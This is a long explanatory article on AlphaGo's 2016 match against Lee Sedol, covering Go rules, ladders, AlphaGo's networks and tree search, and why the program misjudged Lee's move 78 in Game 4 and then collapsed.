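# AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in Game 4 and the early blind spots of neural Go engines

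## Go, ladders and how AlphaGo chose its moves in 2016

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, wrote the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. It lost Game 4 after it failed to foresee Lee's move 78 and then played a run of bad moves. From 2017 other groups released open-source programs that used the same ideas, most notably Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. These became stronger than professionals but still misread ladders, a tactic that beginners learn. AlphaGo and these later programs each had a blind spot, a kind of position that they misjudged even though they were strong elsewhere.

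Much of the explanation lies in what information the neural networks received and how the search divided its effort between moves. Understanding both requires some basic knowledge of Go.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and its owner usually has one move to save it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once and most rule sets forbid placing a stone that has no liberty and captures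 nothing.

Another rule prevents endless repetition. Suppose Black captures a single white stone and White could immediately capture the stone that took it, returning the board to its previous position. The players could repeat this forever. This situation is called a ko, and the rule bars White from retaking at once. White must first play elsewhere, ideally a ko threat, which is a move that Black would lose too much by ignoring. Once Black answers, the board has changed and White may retake the ko, so Black then needs a threat. A large ko can decide a game, so ko threats are worth saving, and using them up for nothing hurts a player even if no stones are captured.

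The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. The match in Seoul used Chinese rules, under which a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points those stones surround, called territory. Moving first is an advantage, so White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi. The komi for the match was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw.

### Ladders

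A ladder is a chase in which one side repeatedly puts a group in atari until the group runs out of room. The diagram shows a ladder on a 7-by-7 board. X marks the black stones and O the white stone in the starting position. The numbers give the order of play, with Black playing the odd moves and White the even ones.

```
     A   B   C   D   E   F   G
7    .   .   .   .   .  13   *
6    .   .   .   .   9  12  14
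5    .   .   .   5   8  10  11
4    .   .   1   4   6   7   .
3    .   X   O   2   3   .   .
2    .   .   X   X   .   .   .
1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

The white stone at C3 starts with two liberties, C4 and D3. Black 1 takes C4, putting the stone in atari. White's only way out is to extend to D3 with move 2, which gives the two-stone group two liberties, D4 and E3. Black 3 takes E3, putting the group in atari again. White 4 at D4 brings the count back to two, Black 5 cuts it to one, and the pattern continues up the board in a staircase until White reaches the edge. White 14 at G6 gains only one liberty, the point marked with an asterisk, because there is no line beyond G. Black plays there and captures all eight stones.

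Now add one white stone at F6 before the chase begins.

```
     A   B   C   D   E   F   G
7    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
6    .   .   .   .   9   O   .
5    .   .   .   5   8  10   .
4    .   .   1   4   6   7   .
3    .   X   O   2   3   .   .
2    .   .   X   X   .   .   .
1    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

The first nine moves are the same, but White 10 at F5 joins the stone at F6, giving the group three liberties: F7, G5 and G6. Black can fill only one of them, so there is no atari and the chase has failed. The stone at F6 is called a ladder breaker. White also threatens to play D6, which would put Black's stones at D5 and E6 in atari at the same time, and Black could save only one of them.

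Misreading a ladder therefore hurts either player. A player who runs when the ladder works loses more stones with every move, while a player who chases when it doesn't is left with a string of weak stones. On a full-size board, the sequence can run past 50 moves and end in the opposite corner. Even amateurs can read it, because nearly every move is forced and they can follow the diagonal to check whether a stone stands in the way. Strong players also place ladder breakers deliberately, choosing a move that makes a second threat nearby so that the opponent can answer only one.

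### The networks and what they received

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played at a faster pace. Lee played a newer version five months later. DeepMind did not publish its design at the time, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the successor AlphaGo Zero, describes the Lee version as "similar in most regards" to the Fan Hui version and lists the main differences. The 2016 paper, with a few corrections, is therefore the best guide to the program Lee played.

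AlphaGo had a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability of being the right one to play or examine. DeepMind took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server, kept one million for testing and trained the network on the rest, adjusting it each time to make the human's move more probable. At its best, the network picked the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The probability the network gives a move, before any search, is called the move's prior. AlphaGo's priors were in effect estimates of how likely a strong human was to play a move, which is not quite the same as how good the move is.

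DeepMind also trained an alternative policy network by self-play against earlier copies of itself, and it beat the human-trained network in more than 80% of their games. But the full program got better results with the human-trained network. The search works better with a wider set of candidates, and Silver and colleagues suggest that humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while a network trained purely to win concentrates on one.

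The value network estimates who will win from a position. It outputs a number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions from training and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each, after which the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. For the Lee match, DeepMind had the whole program, including its search, play fast games against itself, trained the value network on the results, and repeated the cycle several times.

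A third component, the fast simulation, was much cruder. AlphaGo quickly played a game to the end from the position it was examining and recorded the winner. It chose the moves from small local patterns of stones, and they matched a human expert's choice only 24.2% of the time. But choosing a move took 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo gave the value network and the fast simulation equal weight when it judged a position. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, the single-machine program rated 2,890 with both, 2,416 with fast simulations alone and 2,177 with the value network alone.

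Both networks received much more information than the positions of the stones. DeepMind's code first converted each board into 48 planes, which are 19 by 19 grids of numbers that each record one fact about every point. The value network received one extra plane showing which colour was to play.

| Input | Planes | What it records for each point |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | Own stone, opponent's stone or empty |
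| Turns since | 8 | How long ago a player moved there |
| Liberties | 8 | Liberties of the group on that point |
| Capture size | 8 | Opposing stones that a move there would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | Own stones that a move there would expose to capture |
| Liberties after move | 8 | Liberties the group would have after a move there |
| Ladder capture | 1 | Whether a move there captures in a ladder |
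| Ladder escape | 1 | Whether a move there escapes from a ladder |
| Sensibleness | 1 | Whether a move there is legal and leaves the player's own eyes open |
| Constants | 2 | All ones, all zeros |

Hand-written code played each ladder out to its end and gave AlphaGo's networks the result in the two ladder planes, so they did not have to learn to read ladders from the stones. The networks were poorly suited to that task. They consist of convolution layers, which apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board, and each layer carries information only a line or two further. Together, the layers in the published policy network reach 13 lines from any point, which can be too few for a ladder that starts in one corner and depends on a stone in the opposite corner.

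The AlphaGo that played Lee almost certainly had these input planes too. Silver and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that AlphaGo Master, the version of January 2017, used the same handcrafted features as the program that beat Lee. They do not itemise those features, but the input planes are not among the changes they list after the Fan Hui match: new training games for the value network, larger networks (12 convolution layers of 256 planes, where the earlier version had 192), longer training and faster hardware.

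It is harder to say how much the ladder planes contributed. In a test reported in the 2016 paper, the policy network received only the first 20 planes, those for stones, move history and liberties. Its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7%, and AlphaGo with this network won 40% of its games against the standard version. But the test also removed all the capture and self-atari planes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder planes. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo later used no such hand-coded inputs.

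### The search

Neither network chose AlphaGo's moves on its own. That was the work of a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines future moves one line at a time, guided by the priors and by the results so far. One pass is a playout. It starts from the position on the board and goes down through moves and replies until it leaves the part of the tree that the search has already built. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest value of

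Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result, from −1 to +1, of the earlier playouts that went through this move, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. P is the move's prior. N is the number of earlier playouts that went through any move from this position, and n is the number that went through this move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Silver and colleagues give it as 5 for the match against Fan Hui. Nothing in the 2017 list of differences suggests a different value for the match against Lee, though DeepMind may have retuned it.

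AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of each line it searched, giving equal weight to the value network and a fast simulation, and added the result to the average for every move in that line. Later programs add a new position to the search tree with almost every playout. The 2016 version added the position after a move only once about 40 playouts had gone through that move. Until then, each visit ran another fast simulation from that same position.

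This example applies the rule over three playouts, using invented numbers. A position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The value of c is 5, and Q is 0 for a move without playouts.

| Playout | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value network | Fast simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | −1 (loss) | −0.4 |
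| 2 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 0.25 | B | +0.4 | +1 (win) | +0.7 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 0.35 | B | +0.4 | −1 (loss) | −0.3 |

Before the first playout N is 0, so all three moves score 0, and the example breaks the tie in favor of A, which has the highest prior. A gets a result of −0.4, the average of +0.2 and −1. In the second playout, A's Q is therefore negative and its n of 1 halves the second term, so it scores −0.4 + 5 × 0.60 × 1 / 2 = 1.10. B, still untried, scores 5 × 0.35 × 1 / 1 = 1.75, so the search tries B. The result is good enough to keep B narrowly ahead, and the search tries it again in the third playout, but this time the simulation is lost and B's Q falls to 0.2. The scores are now 2.20 for A, 1.21 for B and 0.43 for C, so a fourth playout would return to A.

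The search has not yet tried move C, so its n is 0. Its score still rises as N grows, but only with the square root of N and in proportion to a small prior. A move with a prior of one in a thousand scores 0.005 × √N before its first playout. If the best move at that position has a Q of 0.4, equal to a 70% chance of winning, N has to pass 6,400 before the search first tries the unlikely move. (This assumes that untried moves start with Q at 0, as they do in AlphaGo Zero; the 2016 paper says only that their totals start at zero.) The same formula selects the opponent's replies inside the tree, where N counts only the playouts that have reached the position being considered.

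This selective search made the program strong. Go offers around 250 legal moves per turn, and no computer can follow them all to any depth. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997. However, AlphaGo may barely examine a good move, or miss it entirely, if the move has a very low prior.

When time for a move ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most playouts rather than the one with the highest Q, since a few lucky results can inflate an average. If these were different moves, it searched longer. It also kept the relevant part of the search tree for its next turn and continued searching while the opponent was thinking.

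AlphaGo's training counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the score, so the program maximised its chance of winning and not its margin. It would choose a move that wins by half a point 95% of the time over one that wins by thirty points 90% of the time. This is why a program that is ahead may give away points in ways that look careless to a human. A loss by half a point also counts the same as a loss by fifty, so a program that is behind gains nothing by keeping the score close.

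The win estimate is AlphaGo's estimate, after searching, of its chance of winning. It is Q converted to a percentage, so −1 is 0%, 0 is 50% and +1 is 100%. The published version of AlphaGo resigned when the estimate for its best move fell below 10%. In the match against Lee, the threshold was about 20%.

### Lee Sedol and the match

Lee was 33 and held the top professional rank, 9 dan. He had turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles, and he was known for unconventional, fighting Go. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in October 2015 was weak evidence of how it would do at Lee's level, because Fan was a 2 dan. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

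Silver and colleagues later rated the version of AlphaGo that played Fan at 3,144 Elo and the version that played Lee at 3,739, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97 games in 100. The later version ran on many machines with 48 of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks.

According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the match consisted of five games with no handicap, played under Chinese rules for a prize of one million dollars. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. A player used up a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move. All five games would be played even if one player had already won the match. Because of this rule, Lee still played Game 4 on 13 March, although AlphaGo had already won the match with victories on 9, 10 and 12 March.

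## Game 4, 13 March 2016: the position, move 78 and the loss

Lee played White in Game 4, and the first eleven moves repeated Game 2, which he had also played as White and lost. At move 12 he deviated by playing Q5, and he began taking territory in the corners and along the edges. AlphaGo allowed this and built walls of stones facing the centre and the top. Such walls are valuable only if the opponent cannot live in the area they face.

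Lee used a strategy Go players call amashi, which means taking profit early, letting the opponent build a large framework, then invading it late and keeping the invading stones alive. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) records a conversation the day after the game with Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match in English. Redmond said that Lee had been trying amashi since Game 2 and that it had failed until Game 4. Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master of the style, would float around inside an opponent's framework and still take territory while under attack, whereas Lee took all the profit first and invaded at the last minute, which staked the game on one fight. AlphaGo had been winning by accumulating small advantages, and Lee apparently wanted a position in which they would not decide the result.

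Lee's invasion began at move 40. Over four turns he placed stones at N17, M17, J16 and K13, all inside AlphaGo's potential territory. At move 47 AlphaGo started a fight on the right side instead. It gave up four stones there (O10, O11, P10 and Q10) in exchange for a second wall, which ran down the middle and enclosed the invading stones from the right. Black stones at L9 and K11 then closed most of the gap below them.

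The diagram shows the top, centre and right of the board just before move 78. X is Black (AlphaGo), O is White (Lee), and the asterisk marks L11, where Lee was about to play. The column labels skip the letter I, as is standard in Go.

```
      F  G  H  J  K  L  M  N  O  P  Q  R
18    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  .  .  .
17    X  .  X  .  .  .  O  O  X  .  .  .
16    O  .  X  O  .  .  .  X  X  .  X  .
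15    .  O  X  .  .  .  .  X  O  .  .  .
14    O  X  .  .  .  .  X  O  O  .  .  .
13    O  X  .  .  O  .  .  X  O  .  .  .
12    X  O  .  .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .  .
11    X  .  .  .  X  *  X  O  X  O  O  O
10    .  .  X  .  .  .  .  O  X  X  X  O
 9    X  .  .  O  .  X  .  O  .  .  .  .
 8    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The white stones at J16, K13, M17 and N17 are scattered and have no eyes. If they die, the whole top and centre become Black's territory, and Lee's territory at the edges doesn't make up for it. He needed to live inside the enclosure or break out of it. By this point, commentators had begun to think his game was lost.

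Lee prepared for move 78 by playing moves 72, 74 and 76 at G12, G15 and F16, on the left side of the enclosure. AlphaGo answered all three without a mistake. But the stones at G12 and G15 left the two black stones at G13 and G14 with only two liberties, H13 and H14, and a white stone at H14 would now cut them off from the black stone at H15. Lee could therefore threaten those two stones on the left while he fought in the centre.

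### The wedge at L11

Move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, here K11 and M11, which belonged to the two halves of the wall along the bottom of the enclosure. If White could keep a stone between them, the wall would split and the invading stones could run out towards the white stone at J9. At the press conference recorded in *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017), Redmond said the move had surprised him and would surprise most players. Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan, called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it at all.

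The next four moves went as follows, with Black playing the odd numbers.

```
      J   K   L   M   N   O
13    .   O   .   .   X   O
12    .  82  81   X   X   O
11    .   X  78   X   O   X
10    .  79   .  80   O   X
 9    O   .   X   .   O   .
```

The wedge stone had two liberties, L10 and L12. AlphaGo's reply at K10 supported the black stone at K11 and blocked the way to J9, but it took neither liberty and gave White a free turn next to the wedge. White 80 at M10 joined the white stones on the right and took a liberty from the black stones at M11 and M12. Black 81 at L12 put the wedge stone in atari, and Lee played K12 instead of saving it.

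K12 made the wedge work in the game. It left five connected black stones (L12, M11, M12, N12 and N13) with two liberties. It also left White threatening to play L10, which would rescue the wedge stone, link it to M10 and cut Black's wall in two.

Lee had little time to work this out. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that he used up his two hours and two of his three overtime periods, then played for nearly two more hours on the last one, with 60 seconds for each move. AlphaGo was under no such pressure at move 79. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion by Solomon and other amateurs on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a member posted a chart of the thinking times. It shows that AlphaGo spent about a minute, as usual, on its reply to the wedge and longer on move 87.

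### From move 83 to resignation

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it played K10, and the estimate did not drop over the next few turns. Moves 83 and 85, at N8 and P8, were reasonable. They pressed on the white stones at N9 and N10 from below and threatened to bring the four sacrificed stones back to life. White answered at O9 and P9, which put those four stones in atari.

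Then, at move 87, the estimate fell sharply. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) quotes a Twitter message that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted during the game, saying AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". In another message, he said that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but did not detect it until around move 87. Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* reported this account the same day. AlphaGo had therefore chosen K10, L12, N8 and P8 based on an estimate that was already too high.

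AlphaGo's next moves were much worse than K10. From move 87 to move 101 it played Q9, R9, L10, S9, Q13, C4, P15 and T9. Q9, R9, S9 and T9 extended the stones it had already given up towards the right edge, with White closing in on both sides. White captured the whole group of eight stones at move 176. C4 was a single stone among White's stones in the lower left corner. White answered at C5, leaving it one liberty, and later captured it. Move 91 at L10 captured the wedge stone, but White replied at J11, on the way out of the enclosure.

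Until move 87, Black could still threaten to save the four sacrificed stones and so gain a forcing move or a ko threat when it needed one. Losing these possibilities, which players call aji, did more damage than the number of stones suggests. apetresc (2016), who opened the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* a few hours after the game, wrote that AlphaGo "basically melted down" and threw away all the aji it had. Players had seen runs of moves like this before from programs built on Monte Carlo search.

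By about move 92 Lee was ahead. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who analysed the game for the website Go Game Guru, named Black 105, at L7, as the final losing move. Hassabis had named move 79, at K10. Both can be right if AlphaGo lost its lead with move 79 and lost the game with its moves from 87 onwards. The order of events also suggests this, since if AlphaGo had responded to its trouble at move 87 with calm, ordinary moves, its position would have been difficult but not yet lost.

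AlphaGo played well again from moves 131 to 141, but too late to catch up. It resigned after move 180, about five hours into the game, when its estimated chance of winning fell below its resignation threshold of about 20%. At the press conference, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had rated its midgame position as very good, and that Lee's play had then pressured it into mistakes. He said the team did not yet know what had happened and would study the game's statistics back in Britain.

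### Whether move 78 was sound

Black had a better answer at L10, one point to the right of AlphaGo's move, and professionals found it within a day. L10 immediately puts the wedge stone in atari. An missed it while watching the game, but afterwards he posted what he considered Black's strongest line, and a member copied it into apetresc's thread. The diagram shows the first seven moves of that line, with the wedge stone already at L11.

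```
      F   G   H   J   K   L   M   N
15    .   O   X   .   .   .   .   X
14    O   X   a   .   .   .   X   O
13    O   X   .   .   O   .   .   X
12    X   O   .   .  84   .   X   X
11    X  82   .  80   X   O   X   O
10   83  85   X  81   .  79   .   O
 9    X   .   .   O   .   X   .   O
```

White 80 at J11 leaves the wedge stone in atari and attacks K11 from the other side. Black 81 at J10 blocks the route to J9. White 82 at G11 puts the black stones at F11 and F12 in atari, Black 83 at F10 saves them, and White 84 at K12 leaves K11 with a single liberty. The critical move, Black 85 at G10, gives up K11 and protects against the white cut at H14 (marked "a"), which Lee had prepared with his moves on the left. White can then capture K11 by playing K10, but Black plays K9 and keeps pressing from outside. Kim Myungwan, a 9 dan, went through the same line on the American Go Association's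 broadcast and concluded that White does not get enough from it.

Other professionals agreed. In a video analysis, Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5 dan, could find no good reply to L10. Cho Hyeyeon, a 9 dan, wrote that the wedge failed even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position. Redmond had called the move brilliant on the day. Garlock reports that by the next morning, after going over the game with members of the DeepMind team, Redmond was convinced that it did not work.

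There was some dissent, mostly about how much Black would have gained. A forum member relayed an analysis in which White meets L10 with H14 immediately, takes about ten points off Black's territory at the top while keeping the initiative, and picks up about fifteen on the right. White is then behind in a game that is still worth playing. Another member posted lines in which White breaks out after L10, and then found a black reply that the lines had missed. apetresc had asked from the start whether White could get anything better than a ko out of L10, and doubted that White would win one, given the ko threats Black had around N8. (These were among the possibilities that AlphaGo used up in the actual game.)

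Posters in the thread also discussed a rumour that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then among the strongest players in China, had each found variations that favoured Lee. Solomon checked recordings of their commentaries and reported that neither had looked at L10. Gu's praise is therefore good evidence that the wedge was hard to foresee, but little evidence of whether Black could refute it.

Later computer analysis supports the professionals' conclusion. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the Go review service AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo, an open-source engine several years newer than the AlphaGo of the match, and found that KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after move 78. The note is only a few lines long and gives no variations, so it adds less than the professionals' analysis, but it removes the main worry about that analysis, which is that the humans might have overlooked something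 for White.

Move 78 most likely would not have saved the game against the best reply, but that does not make it a bad move. Solomon first called it the strongest of bluffs, then withdrew the word "bluff" as disrespectful, because a trick play is a move the player knows to be inferior, and nobody had shown a better move for Lee.

### What Lee has said about it

Lee was modest about move 78 at that day's press conference. According to a forum member's translation from Korean for apetresc's thread, he said he had expected to find a way through more easily, and when it turned out to be difficult, he thought he might be about to lose again. He said he played move 78 because he could find no other move, and that the praise for it puzzled him. Janjevic (2016), in *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, reports him saying that he had found weaknesses in the software. One, in Lee's view, was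 that it played less well with Black.

On a Korean television programme in 2020, covered in Kim's *Lee Sedol*, Lee said he thought he had won his one game through luck. He later wrote a memoir, *Counting the Stones of Life*. According to The Blue Roof's summary in *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he won with a move he would not have played against a human, which he designed to make the computer miscalculate. He felt afterwards that he had cheated, so he played Game 5 straight.

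The wedge could have been both "the only move left" and "a move designed to cause a miscalculation", though the second description comes from a secondhand summary written years after the match. A player who finds no sound move in a losing position will choose whatever is hardest to answer, which depends on the opponent. Lee does not claim in any of these accounts that the wedge should have worked against the right reply.

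### Game 5 and another early mistake

The rules called for a random choice of colours in Game 5. Lee asked for Black because he had just won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed to let him play Black. Lee again opened by taking territory.

AlphaGo got into trouble in the lower right between moves 48 and 58. It cut into Black's position, and its own group died in the fight that followed. Redmond told Google that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in the middle of Game 4. He suggested that AlphaGo might have missed the "tombstone squeeze", a capturing sequence in which one side sacrifices two stones near the edge so that the opponent fills in their own liberties by taking them. Players learn to recognise this pattern at a glance, but a program that has to work it out move by move must search a long sequence in which most of the moves look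 bad until the end.

Fan Hui, AlphaGo's opponent the previous October, later wrote a commentary on the game for DeepMind, with access to the program's data. *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) gives a different account, in which the group did not have to die. After moves 56 and 57, many live commentators had already found that Black was in difficulty if White simply connected. AlphaGo exchanged 58 for 59 instead, and only then was the group dead. If this account is right, missing the squeeze cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo passed up a good continuation at move 58.

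Fan looked for signs of another collapse and found none. The win estimate had hardly moved, and AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". He thought the choice was foolish for anyone looking for the best move, but he did not think White had fallen behind. The dead stones still made a large move at White 60 possible, because Black's usual way of punishing it would now have let White bring them back to life.

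| After move | What had happened | AlphaGo's win estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | White protects the lower left corner | 56% |
| 59 | White's group in the lower right is dead | Almost unchanged |
| 68 | White has sealed Black into the corner | Above 70% |
| 80 | Lee has made a safe eye with 79 | 76% |
| 90 | Lee's attempt to reduce the centre has failed | 84% |
| 106 | White protects a corner | 86% |
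| 144 | The endgame is close | 92% |

Hassabis called AlphaGo's early play in Game 5 a "bad mistake". An and his colleague David Ormerod, also writing for Go Game Guru, judged that the mistake gave Lee the lead and that AlphaGo did not draw level until about move 90. Fan's figures are the best evidence against this view, but they are AlphaGo's own estimates. In Game 4, AlphaGo's estimate was still about 70% after an error that threw away its advantage, and it took eight moves to fall. A steady estimate after move 59 of Game 5 therefore shows only that AlphaGo detected no problem. On the other hand, the estimate in Game 5 never collapsed and AlphaGo won, so if the exchange at move 58 was a blunder, it did much less damage than the error in Game 4.

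It may even have helped, because Fan thinks Lee, pleased with his unexpected gain, became too careful. At move 79, with his black group under attack inside White's framework at the top, Lee turned back to make an eye when he could have pushed out into the centre. Fan guesses that Lee would have pushed out in nine games out of ten, and that this was perhaps the move he regretted most in the match. AlphaGo's preferred move for Black was to extend, after which it rated the outcome as uncertain.

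After that White stayed slightly ahead. Lee entered overtime at move 150 and looked for ways to catch up, but at move 180 he was still a few points behind. He resigned after move 280, by which time AlphaGo had also entered overtime.

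## Why AlphaGo missed move 78 and then played badly

Accounts of Game 4 often merge three failures. AlphaGo did not expect Lee's wedge at L11, it answered at K10 when L10 was better, and from move 87 it played a run of moves that turned a difficult position into a lost one. The cause of one failure may not explain the others. For example, a low prior can keep a move out of the search until the opponent plays it, but it has no effect after that.

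### Why the search ignored L11

After the match, Google put the chance of someone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind still gives that figure. In apetresc's forum thread, a member recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo's figure was even lower. None of these accounts specifies which part of the program produced the number. It was probably the policy network, which DeepMind trained to predict human moves, so 0.0001 is a reasonable guess for its prior for move 78, at L11.

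The search picks the move with the highest sum of its average result, Q, and a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n). For an untried move n is 0. Suppose that L11 starts with a Q that is 0.2 below that of White's favoured move, a difference of ten percentage points in winning chances. With c at 5, the published value for the match against Fan Hui, the search tries L11 only when

5 × 0.0001 × √N > 0.2

This requires √N to exceed 400, so more than 160,000 playouts must reach White's turn at move 78 before one of them tries the wedge. With c at 1.5, the number is about 1.8 million. A move that is ten times less likely has to wait a hundred times longer:

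| Prior of the untried move | Playouts needed, c = 5 | Playouts needed, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 178 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 17,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160,000 | 1.8 million |

These figures assume that the gap stays at 0.2, and they ignore the favoured move's own bonus, which is tiny once that move has most of the playouts. They also depend on how the program scores a move it has not tried. AlphaGo gave White only about a 30% chance of winning, which is a Q of −0.4 from White's side. If AlphaGo started untried moves at a Q of 0, as AlphaGo Zero does, L11 would have had its first playout early, because 0 is higher than −0.4.

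One playout would have achieved little, though. It would halve the bonus, and if its result was 0.2 below the favoured move, the second playout would not come until N passed 640,000. AlphaGo would also need about 40 playouts through L11 before it added the next position to its tree and began comparing Black's replies. With the gap steady at 0.2 and c at 5, the fortieth would not come until N passed 256 million.

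According to DeepMind, AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions per second. If each position counts as one playout, a minute of search gives 3.6 million playouts, of which L11 would have received about four. AlphaGo also searched while Lee was thinking, but ten minutes of that would have raised the number only to about 14.

The search can still find a move with a prior this low. AlphaGo itself played move 37 of Game 2, which startled the commentators, and Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for that move. Early in a game, many moves are nearly equal. If the gap in value is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the search first tries the unlikely move after 1,600 playouts and tries it for the fortieth time after about 2.6 million, which takes less than a minute. L11 must therefore have had a poor first evaluation as well as a low prior to stay hidden. A lone stone between two enemy stones, with only two liberties,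 could easily be evaluated poorly at first.

AlphaGo, playing Black, had not expected move 78 at L11, but it was still ahead if it replied at L10. Because the move was unexpected, AlphaGo had almost no earlier search of it to carry over to its next turn. A member of the forum thread suggested that its reply at K10 therefore rested on much weaker reading than usual. Another member doubted that more time would have helped, because AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances did not drop until move 87. That doubt seems right, since AlphaGo searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, each time with more earlier work to draw on, and its estimate stayed high.

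### Why AlphaGo answered at K10

David Ormerod of Go Game Guru attributed AlphaGo's play between moves 79 and 87 to a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search neglects sequences that look less relevant, so an important line can stay "off the search radar". This matches the arithmetic for L11, although AlphaGo gave unlikely moves very few playouts rather than strictly discarding them.

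Players objected soon after the game that this doesn't explain K10, because no search can overlook a stone that is already on the board. Whatever AlphaGo missed at move 79 was further ahead, in the moves that follow K10 or L10.

Low priors could still have caused the error there. Suppose that 3.6 million playouts reach White's turn after K10, and that White's best plan begins with a move whose prior is 1 in 1,000, ten times that of L11. If the move looks 0.2 worse than White's favoured reply, it gets about 47 playouts, barely enough to add the next position to the tree. If the plan needs a second move that is just as unlikely, the search would have to send 1,600 playouts to the position where that move is available before trying it once. The search would therefore almost never find a plan that needs two surprising moves, even when neither is as surprising as the wedge.

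Lee's 82nd move, at K12, is a plausible candidate for such a move because it left the wedge stone in atari. Black's move at L10 probably had a high prior, since it puts a stone in atari, which one forum member called his first instinct. But in the line An Younggil considered Black's strongest, Black must also play G10 at move 85 and give up the stone at K11. A search that missed the quiet move at G10 would have rated L10 too low.

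Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, gave a lecture on the match just before Game 5. In *Mastering the Game of Go*, Müller (2016) argued that AlphaGo needed to compromise after the wedge but still played as if it could get everything. An's line supports this argument, since Black keeps the lead in it by giving up K11.

However, low priors cannot be the whole explanation. By the end of move 86, White had played M10, K12, O9 and P9, so their priors no longer mattered, but AlphaGo's estimate had still not fallen. Either the decisive moves came even later, or the program was evaluating the positions themselves incorrectly.

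Hassabis's clarification suggests that AlphaGo misjudged the position. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes a message explaining that by AlphaGo's "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network. Taken literally, this means that the 70% estimate at move 79 came from the value network alone, and that the network was wrong about the game for eight moves. Hassabis was writing short public messages on the day of the match, and may have used "value net" loosely for the program's overall estimate. Even so, this is the most specific evidence about the error at move 79.

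The value network's training on self-play games could explain such an error. If the policy network almost never proposed wedges of this kind, the program would rarely have played them in training, and the value network would have seen few positions in which one had worked. The low prior may therefore have limited both the training games and the search in Seoul. This is an inference from the program's design, and DeepMind has not reported it.

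The fast simulations may have made the misjudgement worse. They counted for half of AlphaGo's evaluation and chose their moves crudely. According to Müller, White's threats in this fight work only when all of them are combined. A simulation therefore tends to end well for Black if White leaves out one threat or plays the threats in the wrong order.

If White needs five exact moves in a row and the simulation plays each with a probability of 24.2%, the rate at which it matches human experts' moves, it plays all five about once in 1,200 attempts. The real rate was probably higher, because some of the moves were answers to atari, which simple local patterns handle well. The simulated Black also made mistakes, some of which would have helped White. But crude play usually hurts the side that needs an exact sequence, which was White after the wedge.

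With equal weights, a value network estimate of 70% and a simulation estimate of 30% would average to 50%. If Hassabis's 70% was the overall estimate, the two components cannot have disagreed in that way, and at least one must have strongly favoured Black. If the 70% came from the value network alone, it does not show what the simulations estimated. In either case, a wrong evaluation is the best-supported cause of the error. Low priors on later moves would then explain why several million playouts did not correct it.

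### Search traps

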